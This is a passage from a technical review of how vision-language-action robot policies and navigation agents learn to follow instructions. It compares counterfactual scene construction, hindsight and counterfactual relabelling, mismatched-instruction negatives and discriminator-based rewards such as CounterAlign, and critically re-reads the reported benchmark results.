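3. Have a controller drive the robot along the new path, and record the movements it actually makes.
4. Keep the result only if the robot completes the task.

The replay in steps 3 and 4 is necessary because the robot's base does not move. Its arm has to bend differently to reach the reflected points, so reflecting the original commands might not work.

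In the original demonstrations of each LIBERO-Spatial task, the arm always approaches the bowl from one side. The reflected demonstrations have the same instruction but require an approach from the other side, so a single memorised movement no longer fits the data.

The second part of ECT is a rule for using the pairs. If one demonstration has scene s, instruction l and action a, and its partner has scene s′ and action a′, the paired loss is

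E[L(s, l, a) + L(s′, l, a′)]

where L is the ordinary imitation loss and the average is over pairs. The formula adds no new penalty. It only guarantees that both partners contribute to the same update of the network. π0.5 produces movements by gradually transforming random noise, and the two partners also share the same noise during training.

To separate the effect of the new scenes from that of the pairing, Chen and colleagues trained three versions of π0.5. One used the original data, one added the new scenes but sampled demonstrations independently, and one added both the new scenes and the paired loss. All three used the same number of training steps and examples per step, and each figure is an average of three training runs.

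| LIBERO-PRO test | Original data | New scenes | New scenes and paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, Spatial | 52.7% | 72.1% | 74.4% |
| Position, Object | 38.3% | 71.1% | 70.8% |
| Position, Goal | 41.3% | 51.8% | 55.5% |
| Position, Long | 12.7% | 29.5% | 34.7% |
| Position, average | 36% | 56% | 59% |
| Task, average | 21% | 30% | 28% |

On the Position test, which swaps the objects' positions, the full method raised average success from 36% to 59%, and the new scenes account for about 20 of those 23 points. On the Task test, which changes the request, the full method raised success from 21% to 28%, but training on the new scenes without the paired loss did slightly better. Success on standard LIBERO stayed above 92% on every suite.

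The gains do not come from having seen the test layouts, since even the most similar new training layout and test layout differed by an average of 6.4 cm per object. More of the original data would not have had the same effect either. When Chen and colleagues increased the original demonstrations from a quarter of the set to all of it, success on the Position test hardly changed on three suites and fell on Object.

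More general training may not be a substitute either. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) tested a policy in its training layouts with changed instructions, and the policy completed 10.0% of the tasks. Adapting its vision-language model first gave 9.6%, and pretraining on robot data gave 8.9%.

### The same method on a real robot and on existing data

Chen and colleagues also tried ECT on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm, which had to put one of four objects in a box. People demonstrated the task by guiding the arm, so adding scenes meant rearranging the table. Each of the three models trained on 400 demonstrations. The first had 100 per object in a single layout, while the other two had 25 per object in each of four layouts.

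| Test | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Unseen positions | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |
| Unseen can in unseen positions | 0/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |
| Two cans exchanged | 4/20 | 12/14 | 20/20 |

For the last test, the researchers retrained the four-layout models without the one layout that matched it.

This is the clearest evidence that spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over several layouts can be far better than repeating one layout. The evidence for the paired loss is weaker, since the difference between 30 and 35 successes out of 40 could easily be chance.

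The paired loss made a bigger difference on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. Its training scenes already have the same drawer, slider, switch and button in different places, so the original demonstrations contain suitable pairs. Putting both members of a pair in the same update raised the share of sequences in which π0.5 completed all five tasks from 58% to 76%. Adding constructed scenes without pairing gave 66%, and doing both gave 71%. The runs with constructed scenes made fewer passes through their larger dataset, which may explain why they scored lower than pairing alone.

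Someone whose data already meets the second condition can therefore try pairing before recording anything new. It is unclear how pairing helps, because it also changes the balance between original and constructed examples, and Chen and colleagues did not separate the effect of that change from the effect of the shared noise or the shared update. The CALVIN result also comes from only one training run per version.

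### The scene must show which action is right

In their first attempt to build new scenes for LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues reflected the objects from front to back. This changed the correct action as intended, but success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

They attribute the failure to the camera's view. After a front-to-back reflection, the most prominent objects stayed in similar parts of the image, so the policy was learning two different movements for the same instruction and nearly the same image. Their other constructions support this explanation.

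| New scenes for LIBERO-Object | Success on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| Front-to-back reflection | 23.8% |
| Left-to-right reflection | 93.2% |
| Front-to-back reflection plus a shift | 97.4% |

Ordinary performance recovered when either a left-to-right reflection or an added shift moved the prominent objects to different parts of the image. A new scene must therefore change the correct action and make the reason for the change visible to the policy. The front-to-back layouts caused no such collapse on the UR5e, so the outcome depends on the objects and cameras. Testing ordinary performance after a short training run would reveal the problem early.

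Recovering ordinary performance was not enough to make the policies grounded. In these preliminary runs, which used one suite at a time, Position success stayed at or below 12%. Training on the new scenes of all four suites together produced much larger gains.

### Words that the new scenes leave untested

ECT helped with some changes of instruction but not others. On LIBERO-Spatial, Chen and colleagues asked π0.5 to put the bowl somewhere new. The official model put it in the original place in 29 of 30 episodes, and the model trained with ECT did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a different object instead, both models still picked up the bowl, and the official model completed the original task in 73% of episodes, compared with 70% for the ECT model.

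The training data may explain this. Across the four suites, the same destination word goes with different places, so the policy has to look for the destination. But every Spatial instruction names the same black bowl, so moving that bowl around trains the policy to find it without training it to use the word "bowl".

The count table should therefore be checked for individual words as well as whole tasks. For each object, destination, relation and verb that people may want to change, the data should include a scene in which changing that word changes the correct action. In the Spatial scenes, this means adding instructions that ask for something other than the bowl, with matching actions.

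## Adding new instructions and actions to recorded scenes

Recording new demonstrations is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to get more from existing recordings. One way is to keep the images and add other instructions that the robot could have followed at that moment. A vision-language model (VLM) can write these instructions cheaply. Getting the matching actions is harder, because a recording contains only what the robot did. If a robot lifts some corn and puts it in a pot, for example, the recording doesn't include the movements for putting the corn anywhere else.

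| Instruction added to the recording | Action paired with it | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Place the corn inside the pot" | As recorded | Another wording of the same task |
| "Move the corn to the pot" | As recorded | A name for one part of the task |
| "Put the corn on the plate" | New | To choose between the pot and the plate |

Only the last addition makes the instruction necessary. The other two leave a single correct action for this image, so they don't increase I(a; l | v). R2R's three descriptions of each path don't increase it either.

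### What the same action can still teach

Training on reworded instructions makes a policy less sensitive to phrasing. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied OpenVLA, an older VLA whose LIBERO version learned one fixed sentence per task. They trained it further on the LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, using 210 rewordings of the ten instructions and leaving the actions unchanged. A control model received the same extra training with the original sentences.

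| Instruction given in the test | Before | Control | Trained on rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Reworded | 47.6% | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Reworded in a style absent from training | 57.6% | 56.4% | 83.6% |
| Another task's instruction | 2.4% | – | 2.8% |

In the last row, success means completing the scene's usual task despite being told to do something else, so lower is better. Training on rewordings removed the drop in performance from new phrasing but didn't change how much the policy depended on its instructions. That dependence was already high, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rewordings would help a policy that ignores its instructions. OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object would have been a better test, since it completed the usual task in 96% of episodes when told the wrong object. But Li and colleagues trained it on rewordings only for LIBERO-Goal,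 where it already needed the instruction.

Training on reworded instructions may not even remove a model's sensitivity to phrasing. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that the success rate of a π0 model trained this way still varied by up to 61 points depending on the wording.

Cutting demonstrations into shorter, separately labelled pieces goes a little further. In *Task Robustness via Re-Labelling Vision-Action Robot Data*, Kuramshin, Aslan and colleagues (2026) did this with a vision-language model, then tested familiar instructions in scenes they had not been paired with before. On single-goal tasks, training on the pieces without rewordings raised the success rate of Octo, a small robot policy, from 7% to 27%. The full method, which includes rewordings, raised π0-FAST's success rate only from 28% to 34%, which is not a clear improvement given standard errors of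 16 to 18 points.

### Hindsight relabelling in reinforcement learning

Writing an instruction to fit what an agent has already done comes from reinforcement learning, where it solved the problem of rare rewards rather than ignored instructions. *HIGhER* (Cideron, Seurin and colleagues, 2019) trained an agent in a small grid world to fetch objects from descriptions such as "a tiny light blue ball". The agent received a reward only for picking up a matching object, which happened so rarely that ordinary training left it little better than an agent acting at random.

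HIGhER turns the failures into useful examples:

1. When the agent succeeds, store the final state and the instruction as a training example for an instruction generator.
2. When it fails, have the generator describe what the agent did fetch.
3. Add the episode to the training data a second time, with that description as its instruction and a reward for success.

The generator was first used after 1,000 successes, when it described about 18% of validation examples correctly, and its accuracy eventually reached 78%. The agent then did nearly as well as one whose failures were described by a perfect labeller. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to VLAs.

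Relabelling works well here partly because the agent makes many different mistakes. Each time it chooses the wrong object, the attempt becomes a correct example of a request for that object. Demonstrations offer much less variety. If a robot always drove down the middle of a hallway, even the most accurate hindsight labels would all describe driving down the middle.

### How CAST creates branches

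CAST, the method of Glossop and colleagues, adds actions that the robot never took. The name stands for Counterfactual Augmentation with Synthetic Trajectories. For a wheeled robot, it works as follows:

1. Split each recorded route where the robot turns, and use its movement to give each segment one of six atomic commands: turn left, turn right, adjust left, adjust right, go forward or stop.
2. Train a small "atomic policy" to produce the movement from an image and one of these commands.
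3. Have a VLM write instructions for the routes the robot really took, and discard those that conflict with the atomic commands. These are the hindsight labels.
4. Treat the boundaries between segments as decision points. Show the VLM the images from these points, the commands and the existing instructions. It picks a point and proposes a different instruction, together with the atomic command that would carry it out.
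5. Give the image and the new command to the atomic policy, which generates an action chunk, a short sequence of eight movements.
6. Train the VLA on the recorded routes and the new branches together.

For example, if the robot drove straight down a hallway, the VLM might propose "navigate along the left wall" and the command "adjust left". The VLM can recognise the wall but cannot reliably control a robot, so the atomic policy does the steering, which it can do without understanding walls. The policy is also unlikely to ignore its commands, because step 1 derives them from the movements it has to predict.

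Glossop and colleagues applied this to indoor and outdoor recordings. After filtering, they had 16,000 trajectories with 65,000 hindsight labels and 86,000 counterfactual action chunks. They also adapted the method to robot arms, using 60,000 recordings from the Bridge dataset. In this version, the atomic commands are subtasks such as "move the corn to the plate", and an existing robot policy supplies the movements.

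### How much information the branches add

Let c be the atomic command. Glossop and colleagues show that

I(a; l | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | l, v)

The right-hand side is the information the instruction adds about the command once the view is known. If the action reveals which command produced it, the action must carry at least as much information about the instruction as the command does.

For example, one view of a hallway can have three instructions, each with a different action: "go down the hallway" (go forward), "move along the left wall" (adjust left) and "go to the door on the right" (turn right).

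| Training examples for this view | H(c given v) | H(c given l, v) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded instruction only | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Three branches, equally common | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 bits |
| The recorded branch 80%, the others 10% each | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| Three equally common instructions, two with the same command | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 bits |
| Three equally common branches, each instruction with a wrong command 30% of the time | 1.58 | 1.18 | 0.40 bits |

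The last row assumes that the errors are split equally between the other two commands. It shows that inconsistent labels can cancel most of the benefit of having several branches.

The bound fails if the atomic policy doesn't follow its commands. If the policy drove forward regardless of the command, all three actions would be the same and the instruction would supply no information, but the formula would still give 1.58 bits. The bound also doesn't depend on the labels being correct. A VLM that always swapped left and right would still produce 1.58 bits, and a policy trained on its labels would be sensitive to instructions without being grounded. The case for CAST therefore has to rest on tests rather than on the bound, which Glossop and colleagues present as a simple conceptual model.

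### Results on real robots

Glossop and colleagues tested 27 navigation instructions in an office hallway, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials of each. Their control was the same VLA trained with hindsight labels but no counterfactual ones.

| Type of instruction | Control | With counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 7/45 | 24/45 |
| Keep moving along or between structures | 2/45 | 27/45 |
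| Go to a place described by its relation to something | 14/45 | 17/45 |
| All | 23/135 | 68/135 |

They report a success rate of 53%, a gain of 27 percentage points. Their results for each instruction, totaled in the table, give a rate of 50% and a gain of 33 points. Either gain is large, but the improvement varies by instruction. The control succeeded in all ten trials of "move to the left of the pillar" and "move to the right of the pillar", while the policy with counterfactual labels succeeded in two. The extra labels apparently made some instructions harder to follow.

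Two other comparisons help explain the gain. When a VLM chose commands for the atomic policy during the test, the robot succeeded in only 26 of 135 trials. The same kinds of components were more useful for producing training data, perhaps because the labelling VLM saw images from the whole route. A network trained on the CAST data without a pretrained VLM at its core succeeded in 44 trials, more than the control, which had one. This suggests that the labels matter a good deal, whatever the network.

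The robot-arm test had six tasks with ten trials each, repeated with and without distractors, which are extra objects that make other tasks possible.

| Scene | Control | With counterfactual labels |
|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 32/60 | 35/60 |
| Distractors | 19/60 | 32/60 |

Glossop and colleagues describe the gain with distractors as a doubling, based on a printed total of 35, but their six task results add up to 32. Results did not clearly improve in scenes without distractors, where the robot could work out the task by looking. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, reports the same problem in scenes with one obvious target.

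The tasks with three destinations show the change most clearly. With distractors present, the control policy put a mushroom on the plate in 8 of 10 trials when instructed to, but never succeeded when the instruction named the pot or the cloth. The policy trained with counterfactual labels succeeded 4 times with the plate, 8 times with the pot and twice with the cloth. It followed instructions better overall, but did worse with the plate, which the control had favoured.

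### Wrong labels and missing views

Many of the labels behind these results were wrong. Eleven people judged 440 of the navigation labels and accepted about 60% of the hindsight labels and 70% of the counterfactual ones. A label counted as correct only if it had the right objects, the right motion and the right relation between the two. Most errors were in the relation. For example, a robot that had left the path was labeled "Move along the pathway toward the building". Some counterfactual actions would probably have caused a collision.

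HIGhER offers some evidence that training can tolerate such errors. When Cideron and colleagues gave each of the four attributes in a relabelled instruction a 50% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of the instructions were entirely correct, yet the agent still performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. Those errors were random, however, so the agent could still learn the correct associations over many examples. If a VLM regularly misjudged which side of an object the robot passed, the robot would learn the mistake. Checking a sample of labels for each kind of instruction separately would help find such consistent errors.

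CAST also lacks images of what the robot would have seen after taking a branch. The VLA can therefore learn how to start following the left wall, but it must learn from other recordings how to continue. This may be one reason the robot recovered poorly from interruptions. On six hallway tasks, it succeeded in 63% of trials in the morning, but in 37% when a person walked in front of it. Glossop and colleagues suggest that slow control, at four decisions a second, could also be responsible.

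A world model, which predicts future observations from actions, might supply the images that a recording lacks after a new action. *Ctrl-World* (2025) predicts several camera views after each action chunk and feeds them back to the policy, so a new branch could continue for many steps, but errors in the generated images may build up. Navigation benchmarks with scanned buildings avoid this problem because they provide real images for new paths. A speaker model can then write an instruction for each new path.

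Even perfect branches are limited because they contain only requests that the scene allows. *Cartender* (2026), which adds alternative routes and instructions to real driving recordings, addresses this by estimating whether a request is compatible with the scene and reducing the instruction's influence when it isn't. With this change, the system followed 14% of unsupported requests, down from 53%.

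### LangGap: correct actions are not always enough

In a simulator, researchers can avoid doubtful labels by having a scripted robot carry out each new instruction. Hou and Zhao did this for 16 of the 59 new tasks in LangGap. They changed the instructions in four ways and checked that each new task was physically possible. The last two columns compare the original π0.5 with a version fine-tuned on demonstrations of those 16 tasks and all 40 official ones.

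| What changes | Example | New tasks | Original π0.5 | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% | 27.5% |
| Destination | The stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Spatial description | The bowl beside the plate instead of the one beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Action | Opening a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% | 3.3% |
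| All | | 59 | 21.4% | 20.4% |

Fine-tuning brought no overall gain, and success on the official tasks fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. Of these 59 tasks, 43 had no demonstrations, so poor generalisation could explain part of the result. But the policies also did badly on many tasks they were trained on. The next table compares the three runs from the previous section with the other two and gives each run's success on its new tasks.

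| New tasks in training | Official tasks in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 28% |
| 5 | 40 | 0% | 4% |
| 16 | 0 | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 | 40 | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% in the first row is weak evidence that the policy follows language, because a policy trained on one task can succeed by always doing that task. The second row is better evidence that new instructions with matching actions can help. Gains there were largest for spatial descriptions, at 60%, and smaller for new destinations and objects, at 10% to 40%.

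After training on 16 new tasks, the policy did worse than before. Hou and Zhao explain that the original π0.5 could sometimes complete some of the new tasks by repeating patterns from similar official tasks, and that it lost those patterns when training left the official tasks out. This explains the drop, but not why the policy failed to learn the new tasks from about 150 demonstrations of each.

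Hou and Zhao conclude that the model lacks the capacity to learn so many distinctions, but their training method could also have caused the failure. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and each update used only eight examples. The number of updates per task does not explain the failure by itself, since the 16-task run had about 12,500 per task and the successful single-task run had 20,000. Before concluding that the model lacks capacity, it would be worth trying updates with more examples, or updates that always include two instructions for the same scene. The second option would be the reverse of ECT, in which Chen and colleagues fix the instruction and vary the scene.

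## Training on mismatched instructions and trajectories

Imitation learning can't use a new instruction without a matching action, but the instruction can still serve as part of a negative example. If a robot was recorded putting corn in a pot, pairing that recording with "put the corn on the plate" creates a mismatched-instruction negative, and nobody has to work out how the robot would reach the plate. Navigation researchers also create mismatches by keeping the instruction and changing the path.

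When an agent has more than two options, a negative example carries less information than a demonstration, because it rules out one action without showing which action is right. If the agent has K equally likely options, a demonstration supplies log₂ K bits and a negative example supplies log₂(K / (K − 1)). With two options, both supply 1 bit. With ten, the demonstration supplies 3.3 bits and the negative example 0.15.

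The imitation loss covers only demonstrated actions, so researchers use negatives to train a separate model, which scores how well an instruction matches a trajectory. There are three ways to use it:

- as a matching classifier, whose trained weights become the agent's starting point
- as a reward or ranking signal, which scores actions or candidate paths
- as a filter, which removes poor instructions from generated data

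### Making negatives from one route

Suppose a path fits the instruction "Leave the bedroom, turn left at the sofa, walk past the kitchen and stop by the stairs." Each of these changes should produce a mismatch, but may not.

| Change | Result | Why the pair may still be correct | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a direction | "turn right at the sofa" | The path bends both ways near the sofa | Calculate the turns from the path |
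| Swap a landmark | "turn left at the table" | A table stands beside the sofa | List the objects visible at the turn |
| Swap two steps | The kitchen comes before the sofa | The sofa is in an open-plan kitchen | Swap only steps that happen far apart |
| Use another path's instruction | "Go down the hall to the stairs" | The description fits both paths | Discard pairs whose paths overlap or end close together |
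| Reverse the path | It runs from the stairs to the bedroom | A vaguer instruction, such as "walk along the hall", fits both ways | Use instructions that name the start or the end |
| Truncate the path | It stops at the kitchen | The kitchen is within 3 metres of the stairs | Measure the remaining distance |
| Reroute the path | It goes through the dining room | The detour passes the same landmarks | Set a minimum distance from the original and check the landmarks |

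Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, measured how much such edits matter to people. They collected instructions for 340 R2R paths and had three people try to follow each version.

| Instructions | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| As written | 75.1% |
| Steps removed, repeated or reordered | 62.6% |
| Directions swapped | 58.9% |
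| Landmarks swapped | 51.3% |

People reached the goal in more than half of the attempts with altered instructions. Those instructions may still have been inaccurate, since people can notice a mistake and recover from it. But labelling all these pairs "wrong" treats an instruction that usually works the same as one written for a different route. Having people follow a sample of instructions with each kind of edit would show how many labels are doubtful.

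### Matching classifiers in navigation

In *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019) trained a discriminator on R2R with three kinds of negative examples. They paired each instruction with another path from the same building, a version of its own path with the middle shuffled, or a random walk that shared only one end with the original path.

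The network compares every word with every viewpoint. For each word, it gives the most weight to the viewpoints that match best. It then combines the words, giving the most weight to those that match worst, so one phrase that matches nothing on the path can lower the whole score.

Accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a correct pair scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing gives 50%. A discriminator whose only negatives in training were other paths from the same building reached 83% on negatives of that kind, but 64.5% on shuffled paths and random walks. It could solve the easier cases from the endpoints alone, since "Exit the bedroom" cannot describe a path that starts in a bathroom. Training on all three kinds together gave 72.0% on the harder cases, and starting with the easy kind before adding the others gave 76.2%.

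Starting a navigation agent from the discriminator's weights raised its success rate in unseen buildings from 36.0% to 39.1%, but its SPL, which penalises detours, fell from 29.0% to 26.8%.

The same group got better results with a stronger agent in *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2019). They combined matching with a second task, predicting the next view using a contrastive loss called InfoNCE.

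| Pretraining | Success, seen buildings | Success, unseen buildings | SPL, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 41.1% | 32.7% |
| Matching | 51.8% | 44.8% | 42.0% |
| Next view | 34.6% | 33.7% | 20.6% |
| Both | 55.8% | 46.1% | 43.0% |

Matching clearly helped in new buildings. In familiar buildings, where the test used new instructions, success fell with matching alone and hardly changed with both tasks. These results do not show whether matching weakened the scene shortcut, because they do not compare different instructions given from the same starting view.

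### Filtering generated instructions

Earlier researchers had used a speaker model to write about 170,000 extra instructions for paths in R2R's training buildings. Many of these instructions described the start and end of the path well but matched little of the middle. Huang and colleagues ranked the instructions with their discriminator and trained agents on small selections of them, without any human-written instructions. The table shows the agents' success in unseen buildings.

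| Selection | 1% of the data | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 20.4% | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| Lowest scores | 15.4% | 17.5% | 20.1% |
| Random, from all the data | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.2% |
| Random, from the top 40% | 22.6% | 25.6% | 27.7% |

The discriminator's scores separated better instructions from worse ones, yet the highest-scoring selection did worse than a random one, probably because it was less varied. The discriminator therefore seems more useful for removing the worst instructions, but even that gained at most 1.3 points over random selection.

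Adding the top 1% to the human-written data raised success from 32.1% to 35.2%, close to the 36.0% from adding everything. But the experiment didn't include a random 1% for comparison, so the gain may not be due to the filter.

A fixed cut-off on the discriminator's score would also be risky, because one that removed most generated instructions would remove many good human ones from new buildings. The average score was 0.68 for human instructions in training buildings, 0.50 for generated instructions and 0.38 for human instructions in new buildings.

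Zhao and colleagues trained their own matching model with altered instructions as well as altered paths. They tested it on human-written and generated instructions that people had tried to follow, counting an instruction as good if at least two of three people reached the goal.

| Matching model | AUC, swapped directions | AUC, swapped landmarks | AUC, instructions people had tried |
|---|---|---|---|
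| Huang and colleagues' design | 80.3% | 89.4% | 52.3% |
| New design, classification loss only | 89.5% | 88.4% | 57.6% |
| Full method | 84.6% | 86.7% | 73.7% |
| Full method without altered negatives | 71.1% | 71.0% | 69.7% |

The first two models detected artificial mistakes well but were little better than chance at recognising instructions that people could follow, so high accuracy on the negatives used in training is poor evidence that a model is useful. In the full method, the altered negatives added 4 points on the real instructions. A contrastive loss, which compares each instruction with the other paths in the same training batch, added more. The resulting model also worked better as a filter, and agents trained on its top-ranked instructions consistently beat agents trained on random selections of the same size.

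### Ranking candidate paths

A matching model can also choose the route directly. In *Improving Vision-and-Language Navigation with Image-Text Pairs from the Web*, Majumdar, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) had an existing agent propose several paths through a building it had already explored. Their model, VLN-BERT, scored each path against the instruction and selected the one that scored highest. During training, it chose among four proposed paths, only one of which ended within 3 metres of the goal.

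These negatives are mistakes that an agent might make, so they are less artificial than edited paths. But the labels depend only on where a path ends, so a path that reaches the goal by the wrong route counts as correct.

Combined with a speaker and a follower, VLN-BERT reached a 73% success rate on R2R's final test, 4 points above the previous best. Pretraining on captioned web images added 9.2 points to the success rate of VLN-BERT alone, so the improvement did not come only from negatives. The method does not train the follower, and it needs a map. Because the leaderboard counts the length of all 30 candidate paths, the average length is 687 metres and the SPL is 0.01.

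Guhur, Tapaswi and colleagues (2021), in *Airbert*, added a loss for the order of steps. They shuffled either the images or the captions of a correct pair X⁺ to make negatives X₁⁻, X₂⁻ and so on. With f as the matching score, the shuffling loss is

−log [exp f(X⁺) / (exp f(X⁺) + Σ exp f(Xₙ⁻))]

which is small when the correct order scores well above the shuffled ones. They compared shuffling with other additions to VLN-BERT's final training stage.

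| Addition | Success, unseen buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Two more wrong paths | 59.1% |
| Extra attention to keywords, no new negatives | 61.4% |
| Two instructions with keywords replaced | 61.6% |
| Two shuffled paths | 62.0% |

Adding more negatives of the existing kind did not help, but adding new kinds did. The last three rows differ too little to show which is best, and one of those rows added no negatives.

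The complete Airbert model, which also learned from 1.4 million images from rental listings, reached 68.7%. Guhur and colleagues then had it pick the correct instruction from a set of eleven, ten of which they had corrupted. In unseen buildings, it chose correctly 66.6% of the time when they had replaced nouns, 61.1% when they had swapped nouns, and 49.8% when they had changed directions such as left or right. VLN-BERT scored 58.7%, 52.3% and 45.3%.

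### CounterAlign: from negatives to a reward

More recent work has taken these ideas in several directions. In navigation, *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) combines generated instructions with more detailed alignment labels. In robotics, Kwok and colleagues (2026) use a matching model to rank a robot's possible actions at test time, much as VLN-BERT ranks paths. Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, use negatives to train the policy itself, starting from π0.5 and an existing set of demonstrations. Their method repeats four steps:

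1. Train two discriminators to score combinations of instruction, view and action.
2. Combine their scores into a reward.
3. Train a critic to estimate the future reward that each action will bring.
4. Train the policy on the demonstrations again, with more weight on actions that the critic rates highly.

This is offline reinforcement learning, since the robot collects no new experience.

The adversarial discriminator, D_adv, learns to distinguish demonstrated actions from the policy's own and is sensitive to small errors in movement. The relabelling discriminator, D_rel, learns whether an action suits the instruction. Its negative examples are demonstrations with the instruction or action swapped for another from the dataset.

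Replacing an instruction can easily produce a false negative. While a robot is reaching for a bowl, the same movement is correct for "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bowl on the stove". CounterAlign therefore measures the similarity of instructions by what robots did, and ignores the wording. It searches the other instruction's demonstrations for the moment with the highest value of

similarity of views × similarity of movements

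Only instructions with intermediate values supply negatives. If the value is high, the original action may suit both instructions. If it is very low, the mismatch is too obvious for the agent to learn much from it.

Kondoh and colleagues also replace the instruction and the action together, taking the new action from a demonstration of the new instruction. That action may or may not be right for the current scene, so they leave the example unlabelled. In the training loss, they treat these examples as a mixture of correct and incorrect pairs. They estimate how much of the loss comes from correct pairs, subtract that share, and keep the remainder from falling below zero.

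D_rel could still learn a shortcut that avoids comparing the instruction with the action. It can detect a mismatch from the scene and instruction alone if the replacement instruction never accompanies that scene in the data, and it may be able to do so from the scene and action alone if the replacement action comes from a different scene. D_rel needs to compare the two only if both are plausible in the scene, which again favours data with several tasks per scene.

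The reward is

r = (1 − w) log D_adv + w log D_rel

where both discriminators give values between 0 and 1, and w sets their relative importance. With w = 0.5, an action that scores 0.9 on both earns −0.11. One that resembles a demonstration (0.9) but does not suit the instruction (0.1) earns −1.20.

The critic's estimates give each action an advantage A, the amount by which its expected reward exceeds what is normal in that situation. The policy then learns by advantage-weighted flow matching. In training, π0.5 receives a point between random noise x₀ and the demonstrated action a,

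x_s = (1 − s) x₀ + s a

where s runs from 0 to 1, and learns to predict the direction a − x₀. If g is its prediction, CounterAlign minimises the average of

exp(βA) × ‖g(x_s, s, v, l) − (a − x₀)‖²

where β controls the strength of the weighting. With β = 1, an advantage of 0.7 doubles a demonstration's weight, and −0.7 halves it.

The weight is always positive, so the policy never trains directly on a negative. Negatives only change how much it learns from each demonstrated moment. CounterAlign therefore cannot supply combinations of scene and instruction that the demonstrations lack. If a scene has only one instruction, a policy that ignores language can still minimize the weighted loss.

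The weighting could help by emphasising the moments when the instruction matters most. But in the two trajectories that Kondoh and colleagues illustrate, the advantage was low at the beginning, when the robot usually chooses its target. They suggest that the robot's behaviour is still ambiguous then.

### What CounterAlign improved

Kondoh and colleagues tested the policy on four kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO, with 100 trials for each suite, and averaged the results over the four suites.

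| What changes | Imitation | Offline reinforcement learning without relabelling | Full CounterAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects' appearance | 86.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |
| Wording, with the same meaning | 94.5% | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Objects' positions | 26.8% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| Requested task | 24.8% | 31.3% | 41.0% |

A policy can pass the first two tests by repeating familiar movements, so the last two are more informative. Most of the gain on positions came without any mismatched instructions. Relabelling mattered more when the task changed, and accounted for about 10 points of the 16-point gain.

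Adding negatives alone to the discriminator's training raised success on changed tasks only from 31.3% to 31.8%. A term that discouraged overconfident scores raised it to 35.8%, and adding the unlabelled pairs raised it to 40.5%. How the method handles doubtful pairs therefore seems to matter at least as much as having negatives. Training the policy directly on relabelled examples lowered success to 36.3%.

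Compared with reinforcement learning alone, relabelling raised success on changed tasks by 17 points on Goal and 15 on Long, but only 3 on Spatial and 4 on Object. The tasks in Goal share a scene, which forces the discriminator to compare the instruction with the action. This could explain the gain on Goal, but not the one on Long.

The real-robot tests covered four household tasks, with ten trials each. The researchers only moved and rotated the objects, and did not test new instructions in the same scene. The average success rate over the steps of each task rose from 5% to 20% for cutlery, 48% to 53% for bowls, 80% to 93% for clothes and 60% to 85% for dishes.

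On CALVIN, whose training data is more varied, the share of sequences with all five tasks completed rose only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Kondoh and colleagues suggest that varied demonstrations had already solved much of the problem. Training CounterAlign involves networks with 12.7 billion parameters in total, compared with 3.4 billion for imitation, and requires at least five H200 GPUs instead of one, although the finished policy is no larger.

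### Detecting the edit without looking at the path

A matching model can learn to recognise edited text and ignore the path. For example, swapping landmarks in the worked example could give "Leave the sofa, turn left at the bedroom", which sounds wrong even to someone who has never seen the building.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found this problem in tests where a model must tell an image's true caption from slightly altered ones. On the existing benchmarks, models with no access to the image outperformed the leading vision-language models. Hsieh and colleagues used language models to write more natural false captions, then selected examples to reduce the remaining clues that let a model answer without the image. On the new benchmark, earlier training methods helped much less than their developers had reported.

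For a navigation or robot dataset, the corresponding check is to train the classifier on the instructions alone. If its AUC is well above 50%, it can predict the labels from the text. The same check is worth running on the paths alone, since the way a mismatched path was made can reveal its label. A shuffled path can jump between unconnected places, and a random walk may wander, whereas R2R's paths always take the shortest route.

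Using every instruction and every path in both correct and incorrect pairs removes these clues:

| | Path that turns left at the sofa | Path that turns right at the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn left at the sofa" | Correct | Wrong |
| "Turn right at the sofa" | Wrong | Correct |

If all four pairs are equally common, neither the instruction nor the path alone predicts the label. CounterAlign has partial protection of this kind because its replacement instructions also occur in correct pairs elsewhere in the dataset.

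### Rejecting harmless rewordings

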